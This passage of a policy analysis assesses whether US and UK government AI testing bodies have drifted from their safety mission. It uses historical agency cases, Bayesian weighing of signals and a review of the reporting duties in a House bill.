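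The researchers used a freedom of information request to get the number of certificates issued each month from January 1980 to October 1990. They then used an interrupted time-series design, which models a count's normal monthly variation and estimates whether the count shifted by more than that at the date of a particular event.

Before the 1980 law, the ICC issued about 1,000 certificates a month. In the following year it issued between about 2,000 and 6,000. The month after Taylor's appointment, the number fell by 28%, and it eventually settled 66% below the level that followed the law. The model's coefficients show how quickly this happened:

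fall after k months = 1 − exp[−0.26 × (1 − 0.76^k) / (1 − 0.76)]

| Months after the appointment | Estimated fall |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 12 | 65% |
| Eventually | 66% |

(The first figure is slightly lower than the 28% in the article's text, and the article doesn't explain the difference.) With monthly data, an observer could have seen most of the fall by the end of 1981. Congress held hearings for five years without settling what caused it.

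Taylor's side argued that the market was full and fewer companies wanted to enter. Waterman and Wood replied that a full market would have produced a gradual decline, but this one was abrupt. Their argument is good but not conclusive, because a recession also began in July 1981. However, they considered and rejected an economic shock as the cause, and the number of certificates never returned to its earlier level, even years after the recession ended. The ICC's approval rate would have been a better measure, since the number of certificates can fall when officials refuse more applicants or when fewer companies apply.

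The choice of baseline matters even more. The model's coefficient for the 1980 law is 1.15 on a logarithmic scale, which means the law roughly tripled the number of certificates (e^1.15 ≈ 3.2). A 66% fall from that level brings the number back to a little over 1,000 a month. The 1982 figure is therefore a collapse compared with early 1981 but almost unchanged from early 1980.

The count alone also cannot identify a conversion. Output shifted abruptly in 1980, following a new law, and again in 1981, against what Congress wanted from that law. The law was ambiguous in a way that makes conversion possible. Congress had kept the old requirement that a new company serve a public need, so Taylor could still claim to be applying the law.

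Taylor's public statements were much less helpful than the numbers. He told Congress that he was neither a regulator nor a deregulator, and he favoured slower deregulation. His treatment of staff was more revealing, since he removed supporters of deregulation or moved them to less powerful posts.

### Clean-air enforcement under Reagan

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) resisted for longer. In *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, Wood (1988) used similar methods to study how vigorously the EPA enforced air pollution rules between 1977 and 1985. He found that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has substantial resources and is eager to use them.

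The order of events in the table comes from Wikisum's *Wood*, anonymous student notes with a disclaimer about their accuracy, so the details need checking against the original article. Wood reportedly had two monthly series, one of air measurements and one of actions against polluters.

| Event | Enforcement activity |
| --- | --- |
| Reagan's inauguration, January 1981 | Rises at once |
| Appointment of opponents of regulation, 1981 | Stays high for several months |
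| Budget cuts for fiscal 1982, from October 1981 | Falls |
| Resignation of the EPA's head, March 1983 | Returns to its 1980 level and keeps rising |

Staff apparently tried to get as much done as they could before the cuts. Some of the early actions may also have been cases prepared under Carter. Either way, the first visible reaction to a president who wanted less regulation was a rise in output, and anyone who found it reassuring would have been wrong within a year.

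At the EPA, the budget cut seems to have had more effect than the appointments, the reverse of the general pattern in the seven agencies. According to an article on the history website Bunk, the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch Burford, cut its budget by a quarter and its workforce by 20%. But Congress had approved the lower budget, so staff may have given way both because they had less money and because the president and Congress now agreed.

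Annual figures would have hidden the resistance. Suppose a hypothetical agency takes 100 actions a month in the first year, 110 a month through September of the second, and 50 a month from then until the end of the third. Its monthly averages for the three years are 100, 95 and 50. These averages make it look as if the agency began to give way as soon as the new president arrived, even though its staff took more actions than before for nine months.

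Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, interviewed senior career officials at the EPA and three other agencies that Reagan tried to redirect. She argues that civil servants sometimes obey and sometimes resist, depending on how appointees manage them, how they see their own role, the norms of their profession and the agency's circumstances. She also explains why watching the director is not enough. Reagan's administration made political appointments well below the top, and at the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division it checked candidates' CVs for membership of conservative organisations. Presidents could fill more than 2,300 of these lower posts, where appointees could monitor career staff or take over operational jobs.

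The EPA's staff and budget were also shrinking before Trump first took office. *The EPA Under Siege*, written in the first months of his first term by EDGI, a group of researchers who monitor federal environmental policy, noted that the agency's staff had peaked in 1999. Its 2016 budget was 9% lower in real terms than ten years earlier. The decline had continued under presidents of both parties, so anyone who dated it from Trump's arrival would have blamed him for an older trend.

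Enforcement still appears to have changed under Trump. A later EDGI report, *Sheep in the Closet*, drew on a year of interviews with current staff and recent retirees, who repeatedly said that enforcement was sharply down across most or all programmes. People who agree to such interviews may be unusually unhappy, but the report also used the EPA's own data. Interviews are probably most useful for explaining a fall that already appears in the data.

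### The consumer bureau under Mick Mulvaney

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the closest parallel to the US center because its wording, budget and work all changed quickly. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis to enforce consumer law against banks and lenders. Mick Mulvaney, also the White House budget director, became its acting director in late November 2017. Its founding statute didn't change while he ran it.

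| Date | Event | Kind of signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 4 December 2017 | Mulvaney describes Trump's instructions at his first press conference | Statement by the head |
| 21 December 2017 | New mission wording appears in a press release | Mission wording |
| 17 January 2018 | Mulvaney asks for no new money | Budget |
| 23 January 2018 | Mulvaney tells staff how enforcement will change | Instruction to staff |
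| 12 February 2018 | The bureau presents its new mission in a strategic plan | Mission wording |
| 12 March 2019 | An outside count shows a steep fall in enforcement | Output |

The earliest signal was what Mulvaney said. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Trump Wants to Fix ‘Awful,’ ‘Unaccountable’ Agency* (2017) quotes him saying that Trump wanted a bureau that could protect people "without trampling on capitalism".

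The new mission wording was easy to miss. Money's *Washington's New Consumer Cop Is Gutting His Own Agency* traces it to a press release about prepaid cards. Common Dreams' *Consumer Protection Agency's New Mission Under Trump* (2018) treats it as new on 12 February, 53 days after that release. An observer who waited for a formal announcement would have lost most of the advance warning.

insideARM's *Mulvaney updates CFPB mission* prints both versions. The old one listed three ways of helping consumer finance markets work. Mulvaney's version has four, and the new one comes first: identifying and addressing "outdated, unnecessary, or unduly burdensome regulations". It also drops the word "fairly" from the part about enforcement. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, claimed that the new statement completely abandoned a commitment to protecting consumers, but the old version didn't mention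 protecting them either, except in the bureau's name. The change was real but smaller than that.

The request for no money looked more dramatic. The bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for funding each quarter, and according to Orrick's *CFPB succession update* (2018), no director had ever asked for nothing before. But Consumer Finance Monitor's *Mulvaney forgoes CFPB funding* (2018) reports that the bureau already had $177.1 million and expected to spend about $145 million that quarter. Mulvaney saw no need for such a large reserve. According to American Banker's *'I am not trying to starve the agency,' CFPB chief reiterates*, he defended his decision by saying that no other agency in Washington held a quarter of its annual costs in reserve.

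His explanation holds up for that quarter, because the request didn't require any spending cuts. It would have left about $32 million, enough for less than three weeks, so his next request was bound to be more informative. MLex's *Mulvaney turns down funding opportunity for CFPB* (2018) counted the request as his third retreat from consumer protection in three days. The three decisions aren't independent signs, though, because they could all follow from the same view of the job.

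Mulvaney's message to staff, which Seyfarth's *Under New Leadership, CFPB No Longer Interested in Pushing the Envelope* (2018) dates to 23 January, was more specific. National Law Review's *Mulvaney Outlines New Mission* quotes him as writing that the bureau "won't go looking for excuses to bring lawsuits". He also noted that a third of complaints concerned debt collection and relatively few concerned payday loans. If he was only changing priorities to match these complaints, debt collection cases should have increased while others fell, but if he wanted less enforcement overall, most kinds of case should have fallen.

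The strategic plan repeated the message. The CFPB's announcement quotes Mulvaney as promising that the bureau would fulfil its legal responsibilities "but go no further". National Law Review's *CFPB Introduces New Strategic Plan Under Acting Director Mulvaney* notes that an earlier draft put preventing harm to consumers first, while the final plan began with consumers' access to financial products. A published draft is an unusually good baseline because it was written for the same purpose as the final text.

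Evidence about the bureau's work took much longer to appear. Christopher Peterson of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, classified every public enforcement action from the bureau's creation to early 2019. According to Public Citizen's *Dormant*, he wanted to check the bureau's promises, particularly in the areas with the most complaints. The federation's *CFPB Law Enforcement Plummets Under Trump Administration* (2019) reports a steep decline in the number of announced actions. That report came out almost 15 months after the new wording, although anyone who kept a monthly count could have noticed the decline sooner.

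A fall in enforcement is a noisy signal as well as a slow one. Law360's *CFPB Enforcement Is Down, But The Lull May Not Last Long* reports that actions and fines also fell at first under Biden, though nobody suspected his administration of wanting a weaker bureau. New leaders need time to choose their cases. If enforcement falls in a new head's first year at 90% of converted agencies and 50% of others (both figures are guesses), the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and a fall raises a 30% estimate that an agency has been converted to only about 44%.

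### Reversal and a second attempt

Enforcement at the CFPB recovered after Mulvaney, so whatever he did to the bureau's mission wasn't permanent. Student Borrower Protection Center's *CFA and SBPC Detail 38 Enforcement Actions Abandoned by CFPB Leadership* (2025) lists 38 actions still pending in February 2025, so later leaders had evidently kept bringing cases, or at least pursuing them.

A second attempt had started by then. *Consumer financial enforcement after six months of the Trump-era CFPB* (McCabe, Schick and colleagues, 2025) dates a new phase from February 2025, when Trump fired the director, Rohit Chopra. The new acting director, Russell Vought, stopped all enforcement within days. Under Mulvaney, wording had changed long before anyone could show a fall in cases, but this time an observer waiting for a new mission statement would have noticed too late.

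Eric Halperin, the CFPB's head of enforcement, resigned in February, and his de facto successor, Cara Petersen, followed about four months later after nearly 15 years at the bureau. American Banker's *CFPB's top enforcement official, Cara Petersen, resigns* quotes her email to staff saying that the leadership had "no intention to enforce the law in any meaningful way". Bolton and colleagues found that senior departures are common after a change of president, so the two resignations alone would have been weak evidence of mission conversion. Petersen's explanation makes her resignation much stronger evidence, because she knew the cases and outsiders could check her claim.

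Later events supported her. By July 2026 the leadership had permanently dismissed 23 of the public enforcement actions that were pending when Trump took office, according to Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund's *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB* (2026). These advocacy groups strongly oppose Vought, but dismissals are public record, so their count is easy to check. Permanent dismissals are also better evidence than a slow year for new cases, because they are harder for a later director to reverse than a change to the mission statement.

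### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the law charged the Atomic Energy Commission with both promoting a civilian nuclear industry and regulating that industry's safety. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of its other work to a new energy research agency.

If the commission had spent 80% of its money on promotion in 1970 (an invented figure), an observer could reasonably have called it a poor regulator. But if the share had also been 80% in 1955, it would have been no evidence of conversion. A rise from 10% to 50% at another agency would be much better evidence, even though the final share is lower. The US center is somewhere between these cases, because its 2024 strategic vision already included responsible innovation.

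A steady share of the budget for safety can hide mission drift. There were no commercial reactors to inspect in 1954 and dozens by 1974, so regulatory work could have outgrown the staff even if safety had received the same fraction of the budget throughout.

The 1974 split was an obvious case of displacement, but it could still have confused someone who tracked promotional shares. If they treated the new regulator as the old commission's successor, they would have seen promotion drop from 80% to zero overnight, even if the government as a whole still did the same work. Weingast (1978) covers the budgets of the commission and the new regulator in one chapter of a study of regulatory capture, the theory that agencies come to serve the industries they regulate. Detecting conversion also requires comparing the research agency's budget.

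### Which signals moved first

| Signal | Agency | Direction | Lead or lag | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New chairman | ICC, 1981 | Towards fewer new trucking companies | About a month before output fell | Certificates settled 66% lower |
| New appointees | EPA, 1981 | Towards less regulation | Months before enforcement fell | Staff resisted at first |
| Enforcement count | EPA, 1981 | Up, then down | Rose before it fell | The early rise was misleading |
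| Budget cut | EPA, fiscal 1982 | Down | At about the same time as the fall | Enforcement recovered after March 1983 |
| Mission wording | CFPB, 2017 | Towards lighter regulation | Almost 15 months before the outside count | Enforcement fell, then recovered |
| Request for no money | CFPB, 2018 | No immediate cut in spending | About 14 months before the outside count | The reserve covered the quarter |
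| Halt to enforcement | CFPB, 2025 | Down | Within days of the new leadership | 23 cases permanently dismissed by July 2026 |
| Promotional share | Atomic Energy Commission | Promotion in the mandate from 1954 | None | Congress split the agency in 1974 |

Appointments are the most dependable early signal in the table, but also the least specific. Changes in output are more direct evidence, but they can also mislead, as the EPA's early rise shows. Nobody can reliably predict which agencies will resist. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control*, a later study using data from more than 1,000 public organisations, notes that researchers had made little progress in explaining what helps or limits political control since Wood and Waterman called for work on it.

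### What does not carry over

The ICC issued so many certificates that a large fall was visible within months. The US center published its assessments of Chinese models at a rate of about five a year. If that rate fell by 66%, the center would still have about an even chance of publishing two or more in the following year, which would look fairly normal. Waterman and Wood proposed that a nonpartisan office attached to Congress collect regular output data from every agency, and noted that most agencies already keep such figures for their own use. For the center, that would mean a monthly total of its evaluations, including the private ones.

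The EPA's staff could also resist in ways that a small center's staff probably can't. Wood's finding applies to agencies with substantial resources, and the US center has few. If its leaders wanted to change its work, they might do so faster than at the EPA, with fewer insiders to notice and report it.

The older agencies also had statutes. Senators could warn Taylor at his confirmation hearing that they expected him to carry out the 1980 law, and Mulvaney had to present his changes as following the law that created the bureau. Officials at the AI testing bodies have no comparable statute to square their changes with, so the lack of a visible conflict with the law is less reassuring in their case.

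The hardest problem is that people study cases like the EPA under Gorsuch Burford or the CFPB under Mulvaney because something went wrong there. Such cases help estimate how often converted agencies show a particular signal, but a likelihood ratio also requires the rate among agencies that kept their mission. If every converted agency changed its mission wording, but so did 40% of the other agencies with new heads, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.5. A fairer study would start with every agency that got a new head in 1981, 2017 or 2025, record the signals in the first year, and only then look at what happened to the work.

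## Judging the signals together

Without data on agencies that kept their mission, every likelihood ratio for an AI testing body is partly guesswork. An observer can still set a standard of proof and avoid counting one decision as several signals. As of late 2026, nobody had shown by that standard that either the US center or the UK institute had converted. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that the White House limited what the US center could publish.

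### What has to be shown

A claim of conversion needs three things.

- A baseline purpose, taken from a dated text. For the US center, the best one is the strategic vision of May 2024, which put the science of AI safety first.
- A sustained shift in the work away from that purpose. A reasonable minimum is a year that includes an enacted budget or a change of director. Shorter periods mislead, as the early rise in EPA enforcement under Reagan did.
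- The failure of rival explanations. Starvation, secrecy, a quarrel between offices and an order to every agency each predict something, and the observer has to show that the predictions were wrong.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a comparable standard for regulatory capture in their edited collection, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They reserve the term for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They think scholars had often diagnosed capture too readily, sometimes on little more evidence than a policy that an industry liked.

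| | Regulatory capture | Mission conversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | An account of the public interest that evidence could overturn | The body's own purpose at a stated date |
| Change | Policy moves towards the industry's interest | Work moves to another purpose and stays there |
| Cause | The industry wanted the change and acted to get it | Any cause, once rival explanations have failed |

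The standard for conversion is easier to meet because it doesn't require proof of what an industry intended. A minister could turn the UK institute into a police laboratory without any company asking for it. The observer also doesn't have to decide what the public interest requires. The drawback is that a body that moved from a poor purpose to a better one would still count as converted.

Capture can also happen without conversion. If companies persuaded a testing body to use weaker tests, its purpose and workload could stay the same while it found fewer faults. There is little evidence that companies intended to weaken testing in the American case, and OpenAI's lobbying to preserve the center's power suggests the opposite.

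Carpenter and Moss caution that a policy benefiting an industry doesn't prove capture. Likewise, a test result that helps to sell American AI doesn't prove that the testers' mission has become promotion.

They also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces regulation's benefit. Conversion also varies in degree. A center that moved a fifth of its staff to adoption would have changed much less than one that moved four-fifths, so a verdict should include an estimate of how much of the work has shifted.

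### Signals that share a cause

The figures in this example are invented. An observer starts with a 20% probability that a body has converted. The body then changes its name, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and stops publishing, which has a ratio of 4.

odds before = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

odds after both signals = 0.25 × 1.5 × 4 = 1.5, a probability of 60%

odds after the halt alone = 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%

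Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once the observer knows whether the body has converted. If one decision caused both the new name and the halt, the name adds no evidence beyond the halt, and 50% is the better estimate.

Most real cases fall between these two. The correct ratio for the halt then compares only renamed bodies, those that converted against those that didn't. Suppose a halt follows at 50% of the renamed bodies that converted and 20% of those that didn't, because some governments like to rename agencies and control their publications whatever work they want done. The ratio for the halt drops from 4 to 2.5, and the odds of conversion are 0.25 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 0.94, or a probability of about 48%. Counting only the halt, the stronger signal, would give 50%, so that isn't always the cautious choice.

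The starting estimate matters at least as much. If the signals are independent, two observers who agree about every piece of evidence could still reach different conclusions, because one who started at 10% would reach 40% and one who started at 40% would reach 80%.

A list of warning signs can also only raise the estimate unless the observer counts the signs that did not appear. Suppose 50% of converted centers, but only 5% of unconverted ones, would publish something openly promotional within 18 months. If a center publishes nothing of the kind in that time, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.53, which lowers the example's 60% estimate to 44%.

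For the US center, a practical remedy is to group the signals by the decision behind them, which reduces six signals to two groups. The AI Action Plan probably accounts for the March 2026 focus areas, the consortium's new purpose and the published reports on Chinese models. A White House effort to control testing may account for the deleted announcement, the publication halt and the informal reporting line.

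### Both bodies in late 2026

In the table, "weak" means a likelihood ratio below 2 and "moderate" means one between 2 and 5. For signals against conversion, the same scale applies to the reciprocal of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 is on the border between weak and moderate. The rival explanation for those signals is a way a converted body could still have produced them.

| Signal | US center | Best rival explanation | UK institute | Best rival explanation |
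| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission wording | Towards promotion, moderate | NIST used the administration's language to protect its work | Towards security work, weak | The new name describes what the institute already did |
| Budget | Against conversion, moderate | A request costs nothing until Congress pays for it | Unknown | – |
| Staffing | Against conversion, weak | The testers stay but test for another purpose | Against conversion, weak | Well-known scientists remain while the teams below them change |
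| Publications | Towards promotion, weak | The AI Action Plan asked for reports on Chinese models, and most testing is private | Against conversion, moderate | Britain has no leading AI company to embarrass |
| Silences | Towards promotion, weak or moderate | Security offices wanted control of testing | No clear direction | – |
| Partners | Against conversion, weak | Companies may want official comparisons with Chinese rivals | Towards police work, weak | The criminal misuse team was an addition |
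| Reporting lines | Towards promotion, weak | Officials wanted test results before making decisions | No clear direction | – |

No row contains a strong signal. The two columns also measure different risks, because the worry in Britain is that the institute will become a branch of the police or intelligence services.

A rough estimate for the US center starts at 20% and uses four ratios, all guesses: 2.5 for the signals that trace back to the AI Action Plan, 1.5 for those that trace back to the White House, 0.5 for the budget request, and 0.7 for staffing and partners together. Their product is about 1.3, which raises the estimate to only 25%.

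Most of the uncertainty comes from the halt. Anyone who thinks officials wanted to hide bad news about American companies could reasonably give the White House group a ratio of 4, which would raise the estimate to 47%. Starting at 30%, as some earlier examples did, raises the range from 25–47% to 36–60%. None of these figures justifies calling the center converted, but the higher ones justify examining the next budget very closely.

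The UK institute's new name and its criminal misuse team came from the same minister at the same time, so they count as one signal, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.4. Combined with a ratio of 0.5 for the institute's publications, this lowers the estimated probability of mission conversion from 20% to about 15%.

### Conversion, starvation and silencing

| Charge | US center | UK institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
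| Conversion | Unproven | Unproven, and less likely |
| Starvation | Short of money for its tasks, but probably not by design | No sign |
| Silencing | Probable for test results | No sign |

In the American case, the charge of conversion fails at the second requirement because nobody has shown that the center's work has changed. Its stated aims have shifted towards adoption, and its published evaluations have shifted towards Chinese models. But two people familiar with the center said in July that testing continued as before, and the largest item in the budget request is for more testing. Other explanations, particularly rivalry between offices, also have not been ruled out.

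Starvation requires a closer look at intent. Axios reported in May 2025 that the center had narrowly avoided major cuts, and argued that the resources the administration gave NIST would reveal more than a new name would. The center's appropriation then stayed at $10 million while companies released more models and the administration added tasks, which is a shortage by any reasonable standard. But when a congressman asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the center's resources at a hearing in July 2026, he replied that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. He could have defended the existing budget, so his answer is some evidence against a plan to starve the center, though the administration's request for $27 million is better evidence.

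A modest funding increase might not change much. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that $20 million a year would let the center do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

Starvation could still lead to conversion without anyone intending it. Suppose the center spends its whole budget on testing for dangerous capabilities, and the administration then assigns it an adoption project that takes 30% of its staff time but provides no extra money. Testing falls to 70% of staff time. Two more projects of the same size would reduce testing to 10%, even though no official ordered a cut. A flat budget is therefore a reason to watch new assignments closely.

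The evidence for silencing is stronger. Reuters confirmed that the May announcement was deleted from the center's website, and the reported instruction to stop publishing assessments fits what officials had already done. However, the evidence relies on anonymous sources, which weakens it. The silencing was also partial, since guidance and two assessments of Chinese models came out afterwards.

The UK institute reports funding of £66 million a year, which suggests it isn't being starved of money, but outsiders can't rule out a cut without a comparable figure from before February 2025. Silencing is easier to reject because the institute published critical findings about leading American models in August and September 2026.

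### The case that the mission is intact

Some observers would not see a turn towards national security as a departure. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the US center as having "the right focus" but too little capacity.

The best argument for this view is that governments can do some kinds of testing that nobody else can. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports a speech on 17 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, who said that outside testers help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A university can study whether a model treats job applicants fairly, but it can't easily check whether a model's advice on nerve agents matches classified knowledge. If a small center has to choose, it makes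 sense to concentrate on the second task.

Chemical, biological and cyber dangers are among the most serious harms that the AI safety institutes were founded to study. If the institutes' purpose is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, concentrating on these dangers changes their priorities within that mission.

The testing record also supports this view. FedScoop and ARI saw continuity in June 2025. Since then, the center has tested models with their safeguards removed and helped write advice on AI agents that escape their operators' control.

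I find this case fairly convincing for the period up to the summer of 2026, but it has two gaps. One is that "the right mission" is an argument about whether a change was good, and a good change can still be a conversion. The argument counts against conversion only if the baseline purpose already included the work. That purpose did include work on weapons and cyber-attacks, but the case that it included protecting America's lead over China is much weaker.

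The other gap is that testing can continue while its purpose changes. In March 2026 the center agreed to help the General Services Administration with USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI tools. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) lists the center's contributions, which include ways of measuring security and reliability, guidelines for assessments before deployment, and tools for checking performance afterwards. These are real evaluation work and could stop an agency from buying something dangerous, but they could also become a routine step before a purchase. The number of systems that agencies reject or change because of the center's methods would help distinguish the two, but the agreement as Smith describes it doesn't require anyone to publish that number.

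Gottheimer's own proposal shows that support for national security testing doesn't always mean support for the center. His bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models, normally for 30 days before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the NSA would do the reviews. If Congress passed the bill, the center could lose its main job to the NSA while government testing expanded. An observer would need to track both the center and the government as a whole to see that evaluation had moved rather than collapsed, and that the government had lost a public-facing tester.

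Some members of Congress have doubts about the center's place in the Commerce Department as well as its mission. According to Transformer, they have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War departments because Commerce's main task of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. This risk of future conversion has existed since the Biden administration chose Commerce in 2023.

### Gaming

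Officials who know which signals people watch will first manipulate the ones that are easiest to change. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the same problem applies to counting safety reports.

| Signal | How officials could manage it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
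| Mission wording | Restore the word "safety" to a web page | Almost none |
| Number of reports | Publish one assessment in three parts | Low |
| Job advertisements | Describe adoption work as evaluation | Low until the person starts work |
| Share of budget for evaluation | Define more activities as evaluation | Low without an audit |
| Specialist staff | Keep people whose work no longer matters | High, and it continues every month |
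| Detailed results on domestic models | Publish harmless findings and withhold the rest | High if companies or other testers know the full results |

NIST has set a target of eight published reports on frontier models if it gets the money it requested for 2027, which makes the pattern in the second row more tempting. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber capabilities. With separate reports on its biological knowledge and its safeguards, one model would have had three reports. The extra reports could be useful to readers, but they could equally hide a fall in the number of models tested.

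A rough calculation shows how much gaming weakens an indicator. Suppose 80% of unconverted centers and 20% of converted ones would meet a publication target without gaming it (again, invented figures). Meeting the target then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers a 50% estimate of the probability of conversion to 20%. If half of the converted centers that would have missed the target start splitting their reports to reach it, 60% of converted centers meet it. The ratio rises to 0.75, and meeting the target lowers the estimate only to 43%. Missing the target also becomes less informative, since its ratio falls from 4 to 2.

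Managers may game these signals to protect honest testing from a hostile minister, so gaming isn't always a sign of conversion. For this reason, asking what the body would have to give up to keep producing a signal is usually more useful than asking whether the signal is sincere.

To guard against a body managing its signals, an observer can pair a signal that is easy to produce with one that takes more resources, such as the number of reports with the number of testers, and investigate when they diverge. The observer can also use records that other people write, such as companies' system cards, which are harder for the body to control. Finally, the observer can choose which reports to examine in detail after they come out, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will be examined.

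Observers can also bias the judgment, often without noticing. Someone who already believes the conversion has happened can assign a ratio of 4 to the latest bad news and 0.9 to the latest good news. The best protection is to write down the ratios before the event, preferably with someone who expects the opposite result, and to publish the misses as well as the successes.

### Who could keep the record

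No single group has both access to the center's files and enough distance from its politics.

| Record keeper | What it can obtain | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors | Internal records, spending by activity, interviews with staff | Reviews are slow and occasional |
| Legislative committees | Testimony, documents and classified briefings | Interest follows party advantage |
| Archives | Dated copies of pages and press releases | They hold only what was once public |
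| Outside researchers | Coded publications, departures and system cards | They have no access to private testing |

Auditors are best placed to measure the division of work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, and the National Audit Office, which does similar work for Parliament, could each find out how much staff time goes to evaluation without revealing any company's secrets. But Congress would have to ask the GAO for that specific review. According to FedScoop, the draft Great American AI Act, a wider bill from which lawmakers later took separate measures, would have the GAO evaluate progress in federal AI adoption. In such a review, the GAO could praise the center for speeding up adoption and miss the conversion.

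Democrats in Congress will soon have more power to get answers about the center. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won majorities in both chambers in November and that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration. Their earlier letters about the center went unanswered, but from January 2027 they will control the committees, which can issue subpoenas. They will also have an obvious interest in finding that Trump ruined a safety body. Their findings will be most useful if they publish the underlying documents and ask the same questions about a future Democratic administration.

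The center could get little attention because the promised investigations include bigger targets, ranging from chip exports to surveillance. Some incoming leaders also oppose a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' territory, so jurisdiction over the center could go to a committee with other priorities.

Archives are cheaper and have already proved useful. Commerce removed NIST's May 2026 announcement about testing agreements from its own site, and a copy survives only because EIN Presswire, a commercial press release service, happened to repost it. A library or university could save the center's pages every week for very little money. It could do the same for the UK institute, whose record of publication is good enough that people may not think to save its pages until something disappears.

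Outside researchers can assemble the other indicators, but they have interests too. Much of the reporting on the center's influence comes from Transformer, which discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports work on AI risks. This is a reason to have a second group, perhaps one more sympathetic to the administration, code the same documents, though it doesn't make the reporting wrong.

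### Reporting duties in H.R. 9363

The bill that would put the center into law does less to require better records than its supporters might expect, though it looks like the natural place for such a requirement.

The most useful text is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June. The committee approved the bill three days later. According to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, members amended the substitute before the vote, so some details below may differ from the approved version.

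| Signal | What the bill would require | What could stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission wording | A list of duties in law, and a yearly account of any goals, priorities and metrics | Whether staff time follows them |
| Budget | A yearly figure for the center | The division between testing and other work |
| Staffing | A yearly assessment of gaps in personnel | Who left, and from which team |
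| Publications and silences | Nothing on evaluations, which the director "may" publish | How many evaluations exist, and how many officials withheld |
| Partners | A yearly account of consultation with other agencies | The terms of agreements with companies |
| Reporting lines | A place for the director in White House discussions of AI policy | Who can change or block a report |

The yearly report would go to one committee in each chamber, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it. It would be due within 90 days of the president's budget request. NIST's request for fiscal 2027 came out in April 2026, so the deadline for that year's report had passed before the bill could become law. The first report would probably be due in mid-2027.

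The most important gap is in the row on publications. The bill would require the center to evaluate both American systems and those of foreign adversaries, so it would be illegal to stop testing American systems. But the center wouldn't have to report how many evaluations of either kind it had done. If it stopped testing American systems, Congress might learn of it only by asking. The halt reported in June 2026 would also have been legal under the bill.

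An earlier version, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, would have required the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices. The substitute drops that duty and leaves the center to support NIST's laboratories in developing these documents. It adds a requirement that the center's publications go through NIST's normal internal review, but only as far as the director finds "practicable and appropriate". That could help an observer slightly, because NIST's files would then contain evidence if a report skipped the usual review or changed after it.

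Confidentiality is another obstacle. Information a company gives the center would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the center could release it only with the company's consent. This is reasonable because companies share unreleased models voluntarily. Since the exemption applies to what companies supply, it shouldn't cover a count of evaluations, but officials could argue that even a count reveals something about a company's plans.

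The bill would also change the baseline. Besides measuring risks, the center would have to "support activities to ensure continued leadership" by the United States in AI research, development and evaluation. The June 16 version went further and required the center to ensure that leadership. Either wording would give promotion some legal standing, and a later director could expand it while claiming, with some justification, to follow the law. The bill names misuse, attacks on models, and cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as threats. It doesn't list loss of control, although general clauses would allow the center to study it, so ending that research would not clearly violate the statute.

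Names would remain an unreliable signal even if they were set in law. The bill would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be the center's fourth name, but the bill's amendment to the table of contents refers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The duty to include the director in White House discussions would make one form of sidelining easier to identify. Discussions of a dispute like the one over Anthropic's models could no longer properly exclude the center. The law would also expire after five years, which would force Congress to compare the center's work with its duties before renewing the law. The quality of that comparison would depend on the records from those five years.

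The bill seems unlikely to get that far in its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, and that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped to combine them for a possible vote in December. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the wider AI package before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and the next Congress would have to start again.

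Adding one item to the yearly report would make a new version far more useful for detecting conversion. The item would give the number of evaluations completed, broken down by the developer's country and the risk tested, and state how many were published, how many were withheld and which office decided to withhold them. Most of this could be public, and the rest could go in a classified annex.
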